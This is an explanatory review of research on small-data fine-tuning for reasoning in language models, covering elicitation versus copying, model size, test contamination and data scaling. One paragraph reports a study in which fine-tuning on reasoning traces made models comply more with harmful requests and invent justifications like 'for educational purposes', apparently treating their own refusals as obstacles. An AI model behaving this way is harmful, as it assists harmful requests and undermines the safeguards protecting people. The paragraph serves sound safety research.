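If fine-tuning transfers a teacher model's knowledge to the student, correct traces from the strongest teacher should work best, the gains should stay close to the topics in the examples, and the untuned model should fail on the new problems no matter how many attempts it gets. If fine-tuning instead elicits an ability the model already has, errors in the traces and the topics they cover should matter little, and the untuned model should sometimes solve the new problems. Its own outputs might even work as training data.

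Much of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning elicits abilities the model already has. Corrupted traces worked nearly as well as correct ones, and Sun and colleagues' results hardly depended on the branch of mathematics. Li and colleagues also let untuned models attempt each problem up to 128 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The untuned models needed only 2 to 16 attempts to match their fine-tuned versions, and those that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from fine-tuning. However, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 solved more problems in ten attempts than its starting model did, which is evidence against elicitation.

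The best evidence for copying comes from varying the source of the traces. Du and colleagues compared several sources using the same 50 problems and the same base model.

| Source of the traces | Traces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 50 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, told to think aloud | 2,499 | 12.3 |
| The same model, also shown 20 QwQ traces | 4,953 | 11.5 |
| Those 4,953 traces with checks and reflection added (best version) | 4,953 | 12.4 |
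| People with competition experience (four versions) | 50 | 3.9–5.5 |
| The last human version, edited by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50 | 7.8–10.0 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct comes from the same model family as the student, so its traces are close to self-generated text. Training on thousands of them improved the student less than training on 50 traces from QwQ. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model: long traces built without a reasoning model helped little, while traces from a reasoning model helped consistently. So in supervised fine-tuning, the student does gain something from the teacher that it doesn't readily produce on its own.

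The failure of the human solutions is more surprising, because the volunteers described their thinking in detail and their solutions were almost as long as QwQ's. Later versions added headings such as "But wait...", worked through special cases, and put the steps in the order someone might discover them, but none of this helped. Du and colleagues suspect that 50 solutions in several personal styles were too inconsistent to learn from. People may also leave out steps they no longer notice taking.

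Chandra and colleagues offer another explanation: models learn more easily from text to which they already assign high probability. Training loss started higher on human solutions to MATH problems than on solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT. After training on the human solutions, two small base models scored 17 and 19 percent on MATH500, no better than the untuned models scored with four examples in the prompt. After training on Gemma's solutions, both scored 23 percent. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also improved the results.

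Familiar wording can't be enough on its own, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's traces must have been easy for a closely related model to predict, yet training on them still failed. A good trace seems to need to show a way of working through problems that the student doesn't normally use, in wording it can easily predict. This would also explain why the strongest teacher isn't always the best. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), traces from QwQ-32B produced better students than traces from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. QwQ belongs to the same family as most of the students in these studies, so its wording is probably easier for them to predict.

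The reinforcement learning result in Wang and colleagues' table is harder to explain as copying, because that training used no teacher's traces. The model wrote its own attempts at the sail problem, and the only outside information was whether each final answer was right. Its average still rose to 40.2, within two points of the model trained on 600 critiques. One answer to one problem can't have taught it much mathematics, so most of what this training brought out must already have been in the model.

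## Which models can be unlocked with so few examples?

If a small training set mostly brings out what a model has already learned, the same set should do much less for a model that has learned less. Nearly all the best results so far come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so they may not hold for other models.

### One dataset, two Qwen models

GAIR tested this part of the LIMO hypothesis by fine-tuning two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on LIMO's original 817 examples.

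| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, tuned | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untuned | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tuned | 57.1 | 94.8 |

According to GAIR, the two models share an architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining data, which Alibaba improved for Qwen2.5, especially the mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on LIMO's examples, the older model still scored lower than Qwen2.5 did without them.

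The gaps of 47.1 and 34.4 points between the tuned models include whatever lead Qwen2.5 had before tuning. That lead matters little on AIME, where the same examples clearly helped Qwen2.5 more. It gained 40.6 points, while Qwen1.5 can have gained at most 10, since it can't have started below zero. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 gained only 15.4 points, and Qwen1.5 may have gained more or less than that.

We can't tell from this test which part of Qwen2.5's training made the difference. More mathematical text means more facts and methods, but also more worked solutions that include checks of their steps, and perhaps copies of the test problems. The two models also went through different post-training. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would need to pretrain two models that differed only in the mathematics in their training data.

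### What came before the thousand examples

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 describes pretraining on 18 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as Meta used for the LLaMA model behind LIMA. Alibaba then fine-tuned the instruct models on more than a million examples and applied reinforcement learning. LIMO's 817 examples came after all this and amount to less than a tenth of one percent of the examples Alibaba used for supervised fine-tuning, so "a thousand examples" describes only the last step of a long training process.

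Anyone who can download the model can still do the last step, fine-tuning, with little compute. But we can't infer much from this about how much training a model needs in total to solve competition problems.

Du and colleagues got the base version of Qwen2.5-32B to produce long reasoning by fine-tuning it on 20 traces, so Alibaba's post-training is probably not essential, although its pretraining is harder to do without.

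### Small models and long traces

In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) tried both the s1 and LIMO datasets on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. They also trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,389 problems, without any teacher's solutions. In the table, AMC 2023 is a set of 40 problems from an easier American contest.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
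|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| s1's 1,000 examples | 15.8 | 55.8 | 42.5 |
| LIMO's 817 examples | 15.8 | 65.0 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 |

The model made four attempts at each AIME problem, so the drop from 16.7 to 15.8 is one fewer correct answer out of 120. LIMO's examples made no measurable difference on AIME, although they helped on MATH500. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the AIME score, so the model was capable of better results than either set of examples produced.

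The length of the traces may be part of the reason. Alibaba designed Qwen2.5-Math-7B to handle 4,096 tokens at a time, and s1's examples average about 4,700. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 started from a general-purpose Qwen model that can handle much longer texts. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that fine-tuning nearly tripled that model's AIME 2025 score, so a thousand traces can help a model with seven billion parameters.

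Below that size, short solutions seem to work better. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruct models on 7,500 MATH problems. They trained one version of each model on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and another on short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Long traces | Short solutions |
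|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

Gaps of a point or two mean little, because each model answered each question only once. But long traces start to do better somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters in both families. Size can't be the only factor, because long traces gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen an advantage of 13.7 points but the 70-billion-parameter Llama an advantage of less than 4. Both teachers were Qwen models, so their wording was probably more familiar to the Qwen students.

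Knowledge seems to matter too. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen specialised in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general model of the same size. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, which was better than with either kind alone.

### When more reasoning makes a model worse

Fine-tuning can also leave a model worse than before. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruct models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 traces, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 kept only a quarter of its original accuracy on three mathematics tests, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50 to 45 percent. The larger models recovered and improved with more data, and Qwen2.5-14B reached 66 percent after 32,000 traces. The smallest models never fully recovered. After all 220,000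 traces, Gemma scored 15 percent, compared with 24 percent before training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the damage to errors accumulating over longer answers. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never catches a mistake, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, this is 90 percent for 10 steps but 37 percent for 100. Checking should prevent this accumulation, but only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds.

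After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, the share of the Qwen models' answers that contained some reflection rose from under 5 percent to about 75 percent. But these small models had learned to write "wait" and start again without yet learning to find their mistakes. On arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy dropped by 30 percent.

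This study doesn't show that 8,000 examples are too few. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, they also raised the number of examples used for each parameter update from 8 to 128, keeping the total at roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates. The smallest dataset therefore also had the noisiest updates. The researchers also didn't test datasets as small as s1's.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar dip without changing the amount of data. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics traces and tested it during training. In the table, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the scores after the start of training are averages over three runs.

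| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per MATH500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 22,700 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 6,700 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 5,300 |

After one epoch, the training appeared to have harmed the model's ability to follow instructions. By the end, the model's scores had improved on all three tests, although the examples contained only mathematics. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

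Small sets also work partly because models train on them repeatedly. With the same batch size and number of updates, a model trained for eight passes on 2,500 examples scored 61.7 percent on AIME 2024, while one trained for a single pass on 20,000 scored 48.0. Researchers who find that a small set fails may have stopped training too early.

However, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained little or got worse on every test, even after all eight epochs of training. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

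### Ten examples and the question of format

Small models can improve a great deal from a few short solutions. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions written by its instruct version. They took the problems from collections similar to the tests, then damaged the examples in various ways.

| Ten examples given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on five mathematics tests |
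|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Correct worked solutions | 64.0 |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Worked solutions with disrupted steps | 52.4 |
| Worked solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Five random draws of 10 examples gave nearly identical results, and larger sets did not improve the results. The average score on four tests was 65.3 with 10 examples from each problem collection and 64.2 with 2,500 from each. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from learning the format of a solution rather than from better reasoning.

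They are surely right that ten examples didn't teach the model much mathematics. But by "format" they mean writing out a solution step by step, which changes how the model solves problems, even if it already knew how to do each step. A model trained to give only final answers has no intermediate results to build on, which would explain the drop to 8.3 percent.

Some of the gain may come from format in the narrower sense of how the prompt is laid out. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH500 with each question in the official chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the template. A low starting score can therefore make almost any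 training look effective.

Yang and colleagues gave the same ten examples to other base models and compared those models with the instruct versions their developers had released. The averages in this comparison include a sixth, harder test.

| Base model | Untuned | Ten examples | Developer's instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
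| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 50.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.0 | 16.7 | 41.1 |

Ten examples gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 86 percent of the improvement that Alibaba got from its full post-training. The 1.5-billion-parameter version gained just as many points, so a small model isn't necessarily hard to unlock. But small models have trouble with long reasoning. Training on ten reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.5 to 31.2.

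Yang and colleagues explain the failures by saying that weak models can't absorb the format and strong ones have little left to gain. Neither explanation fits Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 15.0 before training and whose instruct version scored 41.1. The training may have been too weak to change the models much. The researchers trained every model above 7 billion parameters using LoRA with a learning rate of 0.000007, about a fourteenth of the LoRA rate in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. DeepSeek-Math-7B received full fine-tuning, but its scores on four of the six tests were exactly the same before and after, so the ten examples can hardly have changed its behaviour. The failure of this recipe therefore doesn't show that the other models lacked the ability.

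### Had Qwen seen the test problems?

Wu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen had memorised the benchmarks. They gave each model the first 60 percent of every problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
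| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and completed the question about perfect powers exactly as it appears in MATH500, then solved it. On LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 2 percent of the incomplete problems correctly. This is very strong evidence that the pretraining data included many of the older problems.

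It also weakens some of the evidence for unlocking. Reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score, even though random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, but it did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only training with correct rewards gave steady gains. So when ten examples, or reinforcement learning on a single problem, raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on older tests, part of the gain may come from recalling solutions.

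The audit covered models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, not the larger model behind s1 and LIMO, which has 32 billion. Larger models generally memorise more, so the 32-billion-parameter model has probably seen many of the same problems. The AIME 2025 results are therefore more informative than the better-known 2024 ones. LIMO and s1.1 still solved about half of the problems on the 2025 exam.

### Knowledge and habits

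Even before fine-tuning, models also differ in how they approach a problem. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, and Qwen improved far more. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its work and back out of failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either.

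Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well, as long as they showed these habits. Continued pretraining on mathematical text selected and rewritten to contain more of the habits had a similar effect. Evidently, Llama could do the arithmetic but lacked a way to search for the answer, which a modest amount of training supplied.

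*LIMO*'s idea of a template fits this result, since the demonstrations gave Llama something it hadn't shown before. But most of the improvement came during the reinforcement learning that followed. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes how a minimal set of examples taught OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter base model, the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

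Ren and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reasoning habits help a model only if it has knowledge to apply them to. They trained several base models on about 20,000 long traces in which another model solved Countdown puzzles. These traces contain plenty of trial, error and checking, but no mathematics beyond the four basic operations.

| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
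| Qwen3-14B | None | 14.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Countdown traces | 41.7 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics traces | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | None | 1.7 | 53.7 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | Countdown traces | 2.3 | 54.5 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | Mathematics traces | 16.7 | 80.3 |

Countdown traces can't have taught Qwen3 the geometry or number theory needed for AIME. They must have trained the model to work more persistently, using mathematics it had already learned. The same traces barely improved the mathematics scores of InternLM, a larger model from another developer. Mathematics traces helped InternLM much more, perhaps because they supplied some of the missing knowledge as well as the persistence.

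The kind of example also mattered. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on short human solutions to the same mathematics problems. Many of those solutions skip steps. After this training, the model's AIME score barely changed and its programming score fell from 37.5 to 20.4.

A model's score before training does not reliably predict which group it belongs to. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 initially scored 0.7 percent on AIME and 26.3 percent on MATH500, well below InternLM, but reached 39.3 and 89.1 percent after training on the mathematics traces. Its low initial scores reflected how it behaved on the test more than what it knew about mathematics.

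Fine-tuning can also carry over unwanted habits. Ren and colleagues gave three models 300 harmful requests, and all three complied more often after training on the mathematics traces. Training on only the final solutions from the same examples did much less damage. After training on the full traces, Qwen3-14B wrote justifications for answering, such as "for educational purposes", in 67.3 percent of its responses, up from 6.3 percent before. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one.

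## Does more fine-tuning data keep helping?

Even when a thousand examples produce a large gain, the next ten thousand may or may not add to it. LIMA's grades stayed flat as the researchers added data, and s1's full pool of 59,000 examples brought no detectable advantage over the chosen thousand. In other studies, scores were still rising at half a million examples or more. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things, and partly because a larger dataset usually also means longer training.

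### A power law for fine-tuning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, returned to the question LIMA had studied, using tests with an answer key. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, with 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset had. The tasks were math word problems (GSM8K), programming, instruction following (scored with IFEval) and SubQA, whose questions require two facts in sequence. Every run lasted three epochs.

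Scores rose with the number of examples on every task. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the rise with a power law,

$$P = a D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to each model and task. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, so a larger $b$ means a slower rise.

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives 35.5 percent at 100 examples, 48.0 at 1,000 and 64.8 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66} \approx 1.35$. The first increase adds 12.5 points with 900 more examples, and the second adds 16.8 points with 9,000 more, so each example in the second batch adds about a seventh as much on average.

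| Task, Llama-3-8B | $b$ | Rise in score from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.66 | 35% |
| SubQA | 7.77 | 34% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer | 11.90 | 21% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly | 21.12 | 12% |
| Programming | 23.43 | 10% |

The rises are relative, so a 10 percent rise takes a score of 40 to 44. The two IFEval rows use the same test but different training data, and adding data helped more when the data resembled the test. Conifer's prompts contain detailed constraints like those in IFEval, while Dolly's are ordinary requests such as "How do I start running?"

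The formula roughly summarizes a rising trend, and we shouldn't use it to predict scores far outside the measured range. On GSM8K it would pass 100 percent at about 280,000 examples, so the real curve has to flatten before then. The formula can also be well off within the range. For SubQA it gives 28 percent at 1,000 examples, but a model the researchers trained on 1,000 examples for another experiment scored 36 percent. The SubQA test has only 100 questions, so a gap this size is not very surprising.

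The rise seems real, because Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar trend when they tested the GSM8K models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems that was kept private to avoid leaks. Better pretraining didn't make the additional examples unnecessary, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 gained even more points from them than the 8-billion-parameter model. Between 100 and 7,500 examples, the larger model's score on the fitted GSM8K curve goes from 53 to 86 percent, compared with 34 to 62 percent for the smaller one.

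### Format first, reasoning later

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers from Llama-3 models trained on increasing amounts of data. The training examples split each problem into smaller questions and answered them in turn. GPT-4o checked whether each wrong answer followed this format, whether its reasoning was sound and, for GSM8K, whether its arithmetic was right.

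Layout errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as more examples were added, up to the full dataset. LIMA was therefore right that models learn a format from very few examples, but on these tasks fine-tuning could improve more than the format.

The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes correlates more strongly with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$ on GSM8K) than with layout errors (0.93). This adds little, because each correlation is based on a handful of models and nearly everything improved with more data. It's also unclear whether the models learned to reason or became more consistent at reasoning they could already do. The prompts contained no worked examples, so we don't know how many mistakes better prompting would have removed.

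Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared the result with versions trained on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o judged the answers side by side, using LIMA's judging prompt.

| Training data | GSM8K score | Preferred on GSM8K | SubQA score | Preferred on SubQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| Same task, 1,000 examples | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

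On GSM8K, the judge nearly always preferred the model that got a third as many answers right. This is the strongest evidence yet against using preference to decide when a model has had enough data. On SubQA, though, the judge's preference matched the scores. A wrong number in a long, friendly explanation of a word problem is probably harder to notice than a wrong name.

Like Jha and colleagues' benchmark tests, the comparison supports the conclusion that a small set has to contain the right kind of example. It doesn't test whether a thousand examples are enough, since both models were fine-tuned on a thousand.

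### Can fine-tuning teach new facts?

If knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, fine-tuning should be a poor way to teach a model about later events. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. They wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each event. For one event, the direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step question was who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

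The experiment tested the base model and a version first trained on 2,700 SubQA examples, none of which contained the new events. For each model, the new information came either from fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers or from the relevant event in the prompt.

| Model | How it got the new facts | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not given | 8 | 12 |
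| Base | Fine-tuning | 65 | 37 |
| Base | In the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Trained on SubQA | Not given | 32 | 27 |
| Trained on SubQA | Fine-tuning | 81 | 55 |
| Trained on SubQA | In the prompt | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning taught the models new facts. Both models improved on the two-step questions, which were not in the training data. Scores on the direct questions mainly measure memorisation, because those questions were in the training data.

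Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. However, the SubQA model already scored well above the base model before either was fine-tuned on the events. That fine-tuning raised their two-step scores by similar amounts, 28 points for the SubQA model and 25 for the base model. The prior training made a bigger difference when the event was in the prompt, which raised the SubQA model's score by 44 points and the base model's by 22. The SubQA examples seem to have taught the model more about using a fact in its prompt than about storing one. A model trained on LIMA's examples instead of SubQA had a two-step score of 48 with the event in the prompt, about halfway between the other two models.

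Teaching facts this way can also make a model hallucinate more, that is, state false things as fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions without a source text and varied the share of examples that contained facts it didn't know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

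One possible reason is that the model also applies the new answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, by Dang, Hu and colleagues, describes earlier work in which a model that had learned a new fact gave the answer a higher probability even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, treats the problem as a form of forgetting, in which training on new facts degrades the model's knowledge of old ones.

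These results contradict the strict view that a model's knowledge comes only from pretraining, though Zhou and colleagues wrote that it comes "almost entirely" from there. They also show that adding more data to teach facts can make a model worse, which is a practical reason to keep fine-tuning data close to what the model already knows.

### From 1,000 to 800,000 reasoning traces

Most of Raghavendra and colleagues' examples have short answers. Muennighoff and colleagues provide the simplest comparison for long reasoning traces, listing s1 alongside other models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

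| Model | Traces | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The two models with 17,000 traces are 20 points apart on AIME, one above s1 and one below, so the number of traces can't explain the ranking. The models also differ in their teachers and starting points. DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, and the others started from the instruct version. Only s1 used budget forcing, and without it s1 scored 50.0.

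The effect of more data is clearer when the teacher stays the same. The s1.1 model, trained on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, scored 56.7 without budget forcing, compared with 63.3 for a model trained on 17,000 R1 traces and 72.6 for one trained on 800,000. Scores rose steadily, but the model with 800 times as much data as s1.1 solved only about five more problems out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a thousand examples could match DeepSeek's model.

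Sun and colleagues retested many of these models under the same conditions, with eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. s1.1 scored 56.3 percent, OpenThinker-32B (114,000 traces) and DeepSeek's distilled model both scored 64.2, and OpenThinker2-32B (about a million traces) scored 71.7. The original s1 scored 35.8, about 20 points below its published result. Models trained on more data still tended to score higher, but DeepSeek's model did no better than OpenThinker-32B, which was trained on a seventh as many traces.

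### Which problems need more data?

Different problems respond to different amounts of data, which an average can hide. Sun and colleagues divided the 30 AIME 2024 problems into four levels. Untuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved the four easy problems more than half the time, and models such as s1.1 and LIMO solved the ten medium ones more than half the time. Another 12 were hard, and the last four were extremely hard, with scores below 10 percent across the existing models.

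They then fine-tuned the same Qwen model on sets of 100 to 20,000 correct R1 traces, for five epochs each. The number of parameter updates in the table follows from their batch size of 32.

| Traces | Updates | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 16 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 31 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 78 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 |
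| 1,000 | 156 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 313 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 781 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,563 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 3,125 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

On the medium problems, nearly all the improvement came from the first thousand traces. A researcher who tested only these problems would conclude that more data doesn't help. On the hard problems, however, the model scored 28.4 percent with 1,000 traces and about 50 percent with 5,000 or more. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a million traces, scored 64.6 percent.

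Adding more examples helped more than choosing better ones. Sun and colleagues picked about 1,000 traces whose questions most resembled the hard problems in the test, which should have given the model an unfair advantage. This raised the score on the hard problems from 28.4 to 33.6 percent, while a random set of 2,000 traces reached 38.5 percent.

The hard problems mostly need more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. Sun and colleagues broke one geometry problem into four parts and gave them to s1.1 separately. It solved the first two every time, the third 87.5 percent of the time and the last 37.5 percent. If the parts are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem is

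$$1.00 \times 1.00 \times 0.875 \times 0.375 \approx 0.33,$$

and s1.1 actually solved it in three of eight attempts. On another problem, LIMO and s1.1 nearly always managed two of the three parts but usually failed a long calculation of a tetrahedron's volume.

Between 2,000 and 20,000 traces, the average score rose by four to seven points, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts stayed between 77 and 83 percent. This suggests that the additional traces mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, rather than enabling it to solve new ones.

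None of the models trained on 2,000 or more traces solved any of the four extremely hard problems, partly because Sun and colleagues defined that level by the failures of earlier models trained on similar data. They also point out that these models copy R1's habits. One problem asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where the red ones were. The easiest approach is to count cases by the number of blue corners, but R1 persistently tries a more complicated method. Newer models solve almost every AIME problem, so the limit is specific to this student model and its teacher, R1.

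### Up to a million examples

*OpenThoughts* scaled fine-tuning data further than any other public study. It reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset, most using 31,600 examples each. The best methods were then used to build a dataset of 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B generated all the traces, and the student model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

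| Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 41.0 | 89.0 | 51.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 1.2 million examples added 12 to 15 points on AIME but only one on MATH500, where scores had levelled off. On a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts, more data made no difference at any size. Whether gains level off therefore depends on the test as well as the training set. The GPQA gain is probably smaller than it looks, because random guessing would score 25 percent and other researchers have measured the same untuned model at 34.1.

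The 1.2 million examples cover at most about 75,000 different questions, because the teacher answered each question 16 times. In the science experiments, training on 31,600 examples worked about as well with 16 answers per question as with one. The number of different questions may therefore matter less than the total number of examples.

The project's successive releases show how much depends on things other than the amount of data. Its second 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on about a million examples and scored 38.7 percent on AIME 2025. The third was fine-tuned on only a fifth more and scored 53.3 percent, after the researchers changed the teacher model and how they chose questions.

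In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) drew all their examples at random from the same source, which makes the effect of dataset size easier to see. They took questions on subjects from engineering to law and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning traces. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on these examples. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are large multiple-choice tests covering many academic subjects.

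| Random examples | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |

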